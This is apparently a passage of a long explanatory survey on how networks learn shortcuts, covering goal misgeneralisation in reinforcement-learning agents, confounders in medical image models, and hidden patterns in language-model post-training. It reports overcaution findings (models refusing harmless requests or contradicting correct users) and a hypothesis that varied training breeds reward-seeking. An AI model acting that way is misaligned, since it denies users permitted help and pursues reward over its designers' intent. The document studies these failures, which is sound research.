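*Gradient starvation* explains why a network may never get round to the second feature. Classifiers usually train on a loss called cross-entropy, under which an example's influence on the weights shrinks as the model becomes confident of the right answer. With two classes the influence is proportional to

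$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}},$$

where the margin $m$ is how strongly the output favours the right answer. At $m = 0$ this is 0.5, and at $m = 4$ it is 0.018. So once an easy feature has brought an example to a margin of 4, that example's pull on every other feature is 28 times weaker than it was. Pezeshki and colleagues, who developed the theory in 2021, showed that training can in this way capture only some of the predictive features and miss others that are also relevant.

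Their theory ranks features by a single quantity, strength, which Hermann and colleagues criticise for mixing predictivity with availability. The distinction matters to an overseer because the later experiments show that a nonlinear network can rely more on a shortcut even when the intended feature is more predictive. Adding a few conflicting examples to the training data would make the intended feature the most predictive, but that may not be enough to stop the model from relying on the shortcut.

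### Agents trained by reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The shortcut an agent learns this way can be a goal. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

Langosco and colleagues gave the classic demonstration using CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels the coin always lay at the far right, so getting the coin and going to the right earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents still got past the obstacles but often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

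Training may favour the simpler goal here too. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends a mathematical theory of learning to agents and predicts that training moves from simple policies with high *regret*, the reward an agent loses by not acting optimally, to complex policies with low regret. The researchers observed such stages in a small grid world, where regret fell sharply as their measure of complexity rose. If going right is the simpler policy in CoinRun and already earns full reward, training cannot reduce regret any further by making the agent seek the coin.

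CoinRun established that agents can learn the wrong goal, but one game could not show which goal a given course of training would produce. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this question with 108 agents. Each agent was a small image network that navigated a new eight-by-eight maze in every episode. It received a reward of 1 for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for every other step. Three colours and four shapes made twelve possible goals. Twelve agents trained on one goal each, and the other 96 were copies of these that went on to train on a second goal, which was red or black.

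During training an agent saw only its goal, so the colour and the shape always occurred together. The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They drew the pairs from a set of 24 objects, which included one colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on. They tested every possible pair, which gave 276 test environments, and ran 100 episodes in each.

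The agents' choices in these mazes were fairly consistent, even though they had never had to choose during training. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score using the Elo system, which is used to rate chess players. The difference between two objects' scores predicts how often the agent will prefer one to the other. Scores fitted on three quarters of an agent's comparisons correctly predicted its preference in 89.73 per cent of the rest, excluding near-ties. This figure measures how well some of an agent's choices predict its others, not how well its training predicts them.

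Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. For example, the agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. An exception was the agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Crosses had the most influence of any feature and black had the least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

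Agents kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, more so than an agent trained only on the red cross. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it barely learned to prefer the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross preferred crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is much like gradient starvation, because the agent trained first on the red diamond could already reach red crosses by going to whatever was red.

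### Predicting an agent's goal from its training

Brown and Young also tried to predict these preferences from the sequence of goals alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. Let $\phi$ be a list of an object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest, let $w$ be the ten numbers, and let $S$ be a table of how strongly each number affects each feature. The agent's value for the object is

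$$V(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w,$$

and the probability that it reaches the object, when there is no other, is $1/(1 + e^{-V})$. Simulated training on a goal $\phi^{g}$ raises the goal's value towards a fixed target, $1/\tau$. If training runs to completion, the change is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - V_{\text{old}}(\phi^{g})}{\lVert S^{T}\phi^{g}\rVert^{2}}\; S^{T}\phi^{g}.$$

This is the same calculation as for location and shape, where $S$ would hold the scales 3 and 1, whose squares gave the 9:1 split. For the maze agents, the researchers estimated $S$ from the agents' behaviour. The corresponding squared strengths were 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. So an agent trained on a red cross should learn mainly to seek crosses, and one trained on a red diamond should learn slightly more about red than about diamonds, as the two agents above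 did.

The formula also accounts for the effects of earlier training. If the target value is 1, all values start at zero and the smaller interactions between features are ignored, training on a red diamond gives red a value of 0.56 and diamonds 0.44. A red cross then already has a value of 0.56, so training on it adds only the remaining 0.44, divided between red and crosses in proportion to their strengths. Red ends at 0.71 and crosses at 0.29. An agent trained on the red cross from the start would instead end with 0.34 for red and 0.66 for crosses. Diamonds keep their value of 0.44 because nothing in the second stage reduces it.

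To test the method, the researchers added 190 agents whose mazes had contained a second, unrewarded object during training. They fitted one set of 57 constants to most of the agents and used them to predict the choices of the others. The table gives the average error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices, where zero means a perfect prediction.

| Method of prediction | Error on held-out agents |
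|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 |
| The same, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.155 |
| The same, without interactions between features | 0.179 |
| The same, using only the last stage | 0.207 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |

Leaving out the first stage of training made the predictions much worse, so an agent's history matters, though the order of the stages matters less. Constants fitted only to agents with one stage of training gave useful predictions for agents with two. Their error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for assuming equal probabilities. On the data used to fit it, the method picked the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of cases, or 79.03 per cent when the researchers left out the possibility that the agent reached neither object.

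All the agents used the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm, and each sequence of goals had only one training run. Relying on single runs is a real weakness, because McCoy's copies of BERT differed so much from one run to the next. Brown and Young argue that the many similar sequences partly make up for it. They also cite work suggesting that much longer training might weaken the influence of conspicuous features and early goals.

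The strengths probably do not carry over to other settings. Shape outweighed colour in the mazes, but Khanzadeh's digit networks learned hue instead of shape, and Hermann and colleagues report that networks trained on ImageNet classify objects mainly by texture. An overseer would have to estimate the strengths separately for each kind of model and data.

### Choosing among policies a model already has

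The maze agents began with random weights. A language model has already learned many ways of responding before reinforcement learning begins, so the reward may only select among them. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe such a model as a weighted mixture:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x).$$

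Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, $\pi_i$ is one of $N$ policies, and $w_i$ is the probability that the model follows that policy. The policies are conditional, so each may behave differently on different kinds of prompt. In the idealised version, the policies stay fixed and training changes only the weights $w_i$.

Let $r_i$ be the average reward of policy $i$ on the training prompts and $\bar r$ the average over the whole mixture. If the weights come from a softmax, the standard way of turning scores into probabilities, gradient ascent changes the score of policy $i$ at the rate $w_i(r_i - \bar r)$. Barzdukas and colleagues prove two results from this. The first, *concentration*, is that the weight of every policy with less than the best reward falls to zero. The second, *amplification*, applies when several policies share the best reward $r^*$. For two of them,

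$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar r),$$

which is positive if $w_i$ is larger than $w_j$ and some worse policy still holds the average down. The policy that starts ahead therefore gains on its equal.

For example, suppose two policies with perfect reward start at 30 and 10 per cent, and a third that earns nothing starts at 60 per cent. When the third has fallen to 1 per cent, the first two are at about 95 and 4 per cent. Although both earn the same reward, the ratio between them has grown from 3 to 1 to about 24 to 1. If they rely on different features, the model ends up relying almost entirely on the feature that was more common at the start.

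The team's main experiment tests concentration. It uses Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, and multiple-choice science questions that could carry the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The researchers taught the model two policies in equal proportion, using example transcripts. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and "Bob" does the opposite. Every response begins with the name of its policy, so the researchers could count how often the model followed each.

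They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on these rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 0.40 to zero. The model had come to answer as Alice almost every time. Training on label B instead made it answer as Bob and fail under label A. The model had not forgotten any science, since the questions were identical under both labels.

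Accuracy on the trained questions did not change in proportion to the share of Alice's answers, which roughly doubled. The researchers traced the discrepancy to always taking the model's most probable response, which exaggerates small imbalances in the starting mixture. In a preliminary run with ordinary random sampling, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

The researchers deliberately caused this failure by writing Alice's refusals into the transcripts, so the experiment cannot show how often such policies arise in ordinary training. It does show that rewarding a model on one kind of prompt can remove a good behaviour on another kind while every score on the trained prompts improves. The pattern also appeared in larger models, and when the two kinds of prompt came from different question sets instead of carrying artificial labels.

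### Why varied training favours general strategies

Developers can make this kind of failure less likely by training on many kinds of task. On an even mixture of A and B questions, Alice would have earned about half as much reward as a policy that answered both, so training would have favored such a policy if the model had one. But the variety of tasks also affects which shortcuts remain after training.

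*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantitatively describes the pressures that make a model's trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a toy model of such pressures, hypothesizes that more varied training makes a model more likely to end up seeking reward itself, a strategy that can work in any environment.

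Suppose training consists of 1,000 batches spread evenly over 50 environments. At most 20 batches can reinforce a strategy that works in only one environment, while all 1,000 can reinforce a strategy that works in every environment. The general strategy can therefore start out much rarer and still become dominant, but only if what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others. In the toy model, enough variety in the environments can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant however rare it is at the start.

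Training on more environments therefore removes local shortcuts but strengthens any that the environments share. Likewise, comparing hospitals during testing cannot expose a mark that is equally reliable at all of them.

### How far an overseer can predict the feature

How a behaviour changes during reinforcement learning is becoming fairly predictable if an overseer can measure the behaviour beforehand. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to model how a behaviour spreads, based on how common it already is and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. With a single constant fitted on one training run, the predicted gains in reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The equation also predicted, from measurements made before reinforcement learning, whether particular misbehaviours would become more or less common under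 different reward functions.

Chance still matters when the behaviour is rare. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on puzzles, with a group of attempts at each problem. When the right action was rare, each run either learned it everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of whether a run learned the action was the expected number of groups in which it would succeed, and about 35 such groups gave even odds of learning it. If the action appears in one attempt in a thousand and always succeeds, and each group has eight attempts, reaching that number takes about 4,400 groups. Near this threshold, even an overseer who knows everything about the setup can only estimate the probability that a run will learn the action.

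These methods all start from a behaviour or feature that somebody has already named. A grader could detect the misbehaviours in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Brown and Young knew every colour and shape in their mazes, and their table $S$ has a row for each. A factor that nobody had thought of would have no row, and its effects would appear as unexplained error or distort the estimates for the other features.

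An overseer can still use the regularities to decide what to test first. A feature is worth testing early if it is large in the input, has a simple relation to the label, was useful in an earlier stage of training or works in every training environment. But these signs can conflict, even for a known feature. For example, the traces a camera leaves in a photograph are faint, which should make them harder for a network to pick up, but they extend over the whole picture, which should make them easier to pick up. The theory doesn't predict which effect is stronger in a particular network, so this has to be measured.

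## Medical image models that use factors people cannot see

Medical imaging offers more measurements of this kind than most fields, because hospitals record how each image was made. A researcher who suspects that a network relies on the scanner can often look up which scanner took the image. The best-documented cases date from 2018 to 2022, but newer work finds the same problem. *Mask of Truth* (2025) covered different parts of medical images and measured how well networks still detected disease. On chest X-rays, the scores gave strong evidence that the networks relied on regions irrelevant to the diagnosis. On eye photographs used to detect glaucoma, the scores showed no sign of a shortcut. *Mask of Truth* cautions that this result doesn't rule one out, since a network can rely on the right region and still use the wrong feature within it.

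Developers increasingly build medical tools on foundation models, large networks trained once and adapted to many tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) points out that a shortcut in such a network can carry over to several of those tasks.

### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They used the NIH and Mount Sinai images to train a network to detect pneumonia, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

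They measured the network's performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the NIH and Mount Sinai combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Oddly, it did better on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai images than on either set alone, with an AUC of 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

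The explanation is that 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent of the NIH images. About 91 per cent of the pneumonia images therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of the others from the NIH. If one image with pneumonia and one without are picked at random, there is a 73 per cent chance that the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. A model that uses only the hospital ranks these pairs correctly. It ranks 2 per cent of pairs wrongly, and does no better than chance on the remaining 25 per cent, where both images come from the same hospital. This gives an AUC of about 0.86. The researchers tested such a model, which did not use the X-rays, and its AUC was 0.861.

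To test whether the network relied on which hospital an image came from, the researchers built five training sets, each with 20,000 patients split equally between the two sources. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent, and only the division of cases between the sources differed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
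| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on the usual held-out test when the hospital more strongly predicted the diagnosis, but it did no better on the Indiana images. It is less certain whether it did worse on them, because only 39 of them showed pneumonia.

A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal token that technicians place beside the patient helped, but cropping it out would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 per cent certainty. Testing at a single hospital would not have solved it either. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable scans taken on the wards from those taken in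 the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers looked through the images afterwards and only then discovered that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that one machine's images were stored with inverted colours.

### Hip fractures and matched patients

Many of the same researchers then looked for a wider range of factors. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, used 23,602 hip X-rays, of which 3 per cent showed a fracture. Their network detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They also trained networks to predict 19 other facts from the same images, and all did better than chance, with an AUC of 1.00 for the model of scanner and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Most of these facts correlated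 with fracture. The hospital's records of how it had handled the scan, without any image, predicted fracture better than the image network did, with an AUC of 0.89.

To find out whether the fracture network relied on such facts, the researchers changed the test set by pairing the fracture images with images of unbroken hips from otherwise similar patients. The matched characteristics then no longer predicted a fracture.

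| How the test patients were matched | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Not matched | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including recent falls and pain | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.58, so the network did no better than chance. When the team applied the same matching procedure to another group's hip-fracture model, its AUC stayed at 0.99. This suggests that a model that detects the fracture itself can still do well on matched patients, and that the first network didn't fail simply because matching leaves the patients who are hardest to diagnose. The comparison isn't exact, because the other group's data had fewer variables to match.

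This kind of reliance is also a problem for a doctor who uses the model as a second opinion. If the doctor already knows that the patient has had a fall, and the model's score partly reflects traces of that fall, the doctor counts the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient data as if the two were independent. This gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. Patient data alone gave 0.79, so adding the image score still helped.

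In the study, a model predicted the scanner from the image with perfect accuracy. *SHORTKIT-ML* mistakenly cites the study as a case in which the scanner's identity predicted hip fractures perfectly. The matching test shows that the fracture network relied on some combination of patient and hospital variables, but it does not single out the scanner.

### Race in scans where experts cannot see it

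In the best-known case, nobody has been able to identify the image feature the model uses. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally consider impossible. The networks had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, and the AUCs stayed above 0.91 on images from other hospitals. On chest CT, AUCs for whole scans were 0.87 to 0.96 across three datasets, and on mammograms the AUC was 0.81.

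The team tried to explain the networks' ability to predict race with known differences between the groups. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. The researchers then degraded the images with a high-pass filter, which removes broad shapes and keeps fine detail. The networks still did well on images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. They also predicted race better than chance from images shrunk to four pixels by four. Predictions from one ninth of an image were usually almost as accurate as predictions from the whole image.

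The result does not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) trained networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. Their predictions of age and sex generalized from one institution to another, but their predictions of race were less accurate, generalized poorly, and seemed to depend on known confounders, which are other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

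Gichoya and colleagues conclude that medical models can predict race and "appear to make use of this capability" in ways that harm some patients. Their experiments establish that the models can predict race. To argue that models use this ability harmfully, they rely on earlier studies in which diagnostic models performed differently across racial groups, and they acknowledge that their own work did not establish any new disparity.

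### Decoding a factor does not show reliance on it

Part of the evidence about diagnostic models came from a decoding test. Researchers freeze a network trained to detect disease and replace its last layer with a new one, which they train to predict race from the same internal numbers. If the new layer succeeds, the numbers contain information about race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) repeated this test on four networks, using a public collection of 127,118 chest X-rays.

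| Network that supplied the numbers | AUC for White | AUC for Asian | AUC for Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease network, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease network, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race was as easy to decode from the network trained on photographs as from the disease networks. But the photograph network had processed no X-rays during training, so it cannot have learned to diagnose patients by race.

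A factor can be perfectly decodable and have no influence. For example, suppose the last layer receives two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the disease score is $h_1 + h_2$. There are two groups of patients, A and B.

| Patient | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Disease score, $h_1 + h_2$ | New layer, $h_1 - h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ill | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, ill | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A, healthy | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
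| B, healthy | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A new layer that computes $h_1 - h_2$ identifies every patient's group, but the disease score depends only on whether the patient is ill. Glocker and colleagues therefore describe successful decoding as necessary but not sufficient for reliance. Failure to decode the group can still be evidence that the model does not rely on it.

Testing reliance requires changing the factor, or making it uninformative, and then looking at the diagnosis. This is easiest in text, where a single word may carry the factor. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked small language models whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases for which the researchers considered gender irrelevant. Swapping one gender word changed the answer in 9.7 to 53.5 per cent of cases, depending on the disease, with the highest rate for hypertension. The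 models had only seven to eight billion parameters, and the swap changed the prompt but not the note, so the new word may sometimes have contradicted the note. The changed answers are still direct evidence of reliance, which decoding could not have provided.

Researchers cannot edit an X-ray to change the race a model detects in it, because they don't know which properties of the image to change. They can edit features they can name, and *RoentMod* (2026) presents a model that synthetically modifies chest X-rays to expose shortcuts. For other features, they have to use indirect methods, such as matching the test patients or varying the disease rates in training.

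Glocker and colleagues resampled their test sets so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. Most of the difference between groups in recognising healthy scans then disappeared, which suggests that the make-up of the test set had caused it. Some differences remained in detecting fluid around the lungs, and in one of two datasets the model was less accurate for Black patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, though statistical tests showed some association between race and the models' outputs. They caution that their methods could miss a weak effect. Unequal accuracy would not prove reliance on race either, because doctors may have misdiagnosed one group more often, leaving more wrong labels in that group's data.

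### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Decoding can also mislead researchers hoping to discover something new about the body. Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee arthritis. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the networks could "predict" whether patients abstained from beer or from refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) describes the accuracy for beans as moderate.

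A person's diet presumably doesn't show in their knee, but the images also contain traces of the equipment and the clinic. If people near one clinic drink more beer than people near another, a network can use traces of the clinic to predict beer drinking. Attempts to remove such traces had little success, because a network that could no longer use one of them learned another that it had previously ignored. The shortcut was noticeable because the prediction was so implausible. If the researchers had trained the same network to predict a plausible condition, such as future back pain, a similar score might have looked like a medical discovery.

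### Pain that standard readings missed

The same collection of knee X-rays also contains an unseen factor that seems to be real information. Black patients in the study reported more knee pain than other patients, by an average of 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Radiologists grade arthritis on a standard scale developed in the 1950s from work on white British patients. Among patients with the same grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9 per cent of the original gap. This seemed to suggest that most of the extra pain had causes outside the knee, such as stress.

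Researchers then trained a network on 25,049 of the X-rays to predict patients' reported pain instead of radiologists' grades. On images from 1,295 other patients, the network's score accounted for 43 per cent of the racial gap. The score explained only 16 per cent of the variation in pain among all patients, but this was more than the 10 per cent explained by the standard grade.

Gichoya's results raise the possibility that the network recognised race in the X-rays and predicted more pain for Black patients simply because they are Black. The score would then account for the gap without having found anything in the knee. The researchers checked for this and found that the score predicted pain better than the standard grade even within racial groups. They found no evidence that it depended on the recruitment site or on artefacts in the image. The score also helped to predict which patients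 would have severe pain at later visits, after allowing for their pain at the start.

The researchers also retrained the network without any Black patients, so that it could not learn from the data that Black patients report more pain. Its score still accounted for about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the standard grade. It accounted for the full 43 per cent only with a diverse training set. Some of that increase could in principle reflect race itself, but the first fifth is hard to explain that way.

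Patients with severe pain and severe arthritis on the X-ray are likely candidates for knee replacement. If doctors used the network's score in place of the standard grade, the share of Black patients' knees that met both criteria would rise from 11 to 22 per cent. But the team could not say which features of the knee the network used, and they had not tested it on patients from outside the study. That test would be worth doing before anyone relied on the score, given what other networks learned from the same images.

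An overseer who treated every unseen factor as a defect would have rejected this finding. Two checks support it, and neither required anyone to identify the factor. The first tested whether the prediction still held when known confounders could no longer help, and the second tested whether it agreed with something outside the training labels, in this case later pain. The hip-fracture network failed the first check.

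Passing these tests is not always enough. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. In one large dataset, many of the X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the tube. A network that detects the tube might work at every hospital that treats the condition this way, but it would be useless in an emergency department, where patients have not yet had treatment. A factor has to be informative for the patients on whom doctors will use the model, and give doctors information they don't already have.

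### Turning a hidden feature into one that people can name

Checks of this kind would be easier if the overseer knew what the factor was. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, developed a way to find out, using American judges' decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial. The law requires judges to base these decisions on the risk a defendant poses. They trained a network to predict the decision from the defendant's mugshot alone, and it accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation. The detention rate was 20.4 percentage points higher for the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions than for the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was 4.8 points.

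Age, sex, race, skin colour and the facial features that psychologists had already studied explained only 22.3 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions. People guessing the judges' decisions from the photographs did only modestly better than chance, and their guesses did not explain the network's success either.

Showing people real mugshots with high and low predictions would not have revealed the missing feature, because any two faces differ in countless irrelevant ways. The researchers therefore made pairs of artificial faces that differed as little as possible except in the prediction. As Bocconi University explains in an account of the work, they used a generative adversarial network, a type of model that can produce realistic images. In outline, such a generator $G$ turns a list of numbers $z$ into a face, and the predictor $m$ gives the probability of detention for that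 face. Each step of the morphing changes the list in the direction that raises the prediction fastest:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \eta\,\nabla_z\, m\big(G(z)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Stepping the other way lowers the prediction. The realism of the generator matters, because changing the pixels directly could raise the prediction without producing anything a person would recognise as a different face.

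The researchers paid volunteers recruited online to guess which face in each pair had the higher prediction, and told them after each guess whether they were right. They did not interpret the pairs themselves because they might have read their own ideas into them. The volunteers' accuracy began slightly above 50 per cent and rose to nearly 70 per cent. They then described the difference in their own words, and over 30 per cent of them mentioned whether the person looked well groomed. To check that this description was related to the network's predictions and did not merely sound right, a separate group rated real mugshots for grooming. Their ratings correlated with the predictions.

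Grooming explained only part of what the network had found, so the researchers repeated the procedure with pairs of faces that did not differ in grooming. This time the volunteers described a wide or heavy face. Judges detained defendants less often if they were well-groomed or heavy-faced. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters for grooming, and by 7 points for heaviness.

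These are still correlations, and Ludwig and Mullainathan do not claim to have proved that either feature influences judges. But they did test whether people rely on these features. Volunteers playing a judge saw criminal records alongside randomly morphed mugshots, and were more likely to detain the same sort of defendant when the face was less groomed or less heavy.

Whether grooming is a legitimate factor depends on what the model is for. It is useful information in a model that describes how judges behave, but relying on it would be a serious fault in a tool that advises judges whom to detain. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the influence of the face reflects judges' errors, not defendants' risk. A tool that reproduced those errors would score better on a held-out test against past decisions. A list of known confounders might not have helped either, since both features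 were new even to people who worked in a public defender's office and a legal aid society.

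## Hidden patterns in the data that train language models

People can read the text that trains a language model, whereas radiologists cannot see a patient's race in an X-ray. Developers read, filter and approve this text, but models still pick up patterns that developers missed, often because the pattern is spread across thousands of examples that each look fine.

Many of these patterns enter during *post-training*, the stage that turns a model of general text into an assistant. The simplest form of post-training is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns from prompts paired with good responses. These pairs come from separate datasets, perhaps one for coding, one for maths and one for refusing harmful requests, and each dataset can have quirks of phrasing that its makers did not intend.

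### A model that rejects true sums

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in late 2025, can answer "Is 5+8=13?" with "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." *Chunky Post-Training* investigates this and similar failures. Haiku can evidently add, so the problem is that it contradicts the user when it shouldn't. The researchers asked it about one sum in dozens of wordings, twenty times each. Haiku rejected "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" every time, but never rejected "2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The researchers could not find a rule of syntax or formatting that separated the two groups.

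They suggest that such failures come from the separate chunks of post-training data. If one chunk teaches a model to contradict false claims, and those claims tend to be phrased a certain way, the model may learn to rely on the phrasing. Anthropic does not publish its training data, so nobody outside the company can confirm this for Haiku. The researchers could test the idea on Tülu 3, an open model whose developer, Ai2, has released all of the model's training data.

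### How SURF searches for failures

To find more cases, the researchers built SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures), one of several automated searches for factors that influence a model. It needs only a model's outputs and a written rule, such as "the assistant should not say the user is wrong when the user is correct".

SURF starts from a long list of *attributes*, short descriptions of prompts such as "the query is in Russian". In each round it draws up to five attributes at a time, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. It typically does this 360 times. The model under test answers the prompts, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it breaks the rule. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far, and gives each attribute $a$ the weight

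$$w(a) = \sum_{j} s_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \in A_j],$$

where $s_j$ is the score of the $j$-th prompt it has kept and $A_j$ is the set of attributes behind that prompt. The weight is therefore the total score of the prompts that have the attribute. In the next round, SURF draws attributes in proportion to their weights.

For example, suppose a search has kept three prompts: a formal one about a date that scored 90, one in Russian about a date that scored 80, and another in Russian that scored 40. "About a date" gets a weight of 170 (90 + 80), "in Russian" 120 (80 + 40) and "formal" 90, so the next draw has a 45 per cent chance of picking "about a date". The scores usually settle after 5 to 15 rounds. Each search tends to find a different kind of prompt, so the researchers ran about fifteen in parallel.

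The table shows what percentage of the 75 final outputs broke the rule, for four of the five rules they tried.

| Model | Unneeded code | Ignoring the user's other needs, such as distress | Contradicting a correct user | Refusing a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 12 | 52 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 39 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 63 | 23 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 13 |
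| Tülu 3 | 47 | 100 | 85 | 97 |

These scores do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because SURF searches for failures and discards the prompts that a model handles well. A model that refused one harmless request in ten thousand could still score 100 in the last column if the search found enough of those requests. A low score could mean either that the model rarely fails or that the search went badly. The search found few violations of the fifth rule, against unwanted mathematics, in any model, and the researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

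The failures often persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts. They rewrote 45 of the top prompts from each search in twenty ways and sampled 100 answers to every version. Outside the maths category, the models generally still failed in tens of per cent of cases. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, greatly reduced the failures of Claude models but did not eliminate them.

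### How TURF traces a failure to the data

A second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), looks for the training examples that led to a failure. A language model first writes ten attributes for every prompt and ten for every response in the training data. TURF then groups the prompt attributes by meaning into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same attribute.

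Given a prompt and a bad response, it proceeds in four steps:

1. One language model describes the response in ten attributes without knowing which rule it broke. Another, which knows the rule, picks the attributes most responsible for the failure.
2. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data.
3. It looks up the prompts that went with those responses and counts how many fall into each cluster.
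4. It assigns the attributes of the failing prompt to clusters too. The one whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in response to formally worded questions unrelated to programming. TURF picked out "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" as the trigger, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 per cent of those occurrences are in a single coding dataset.

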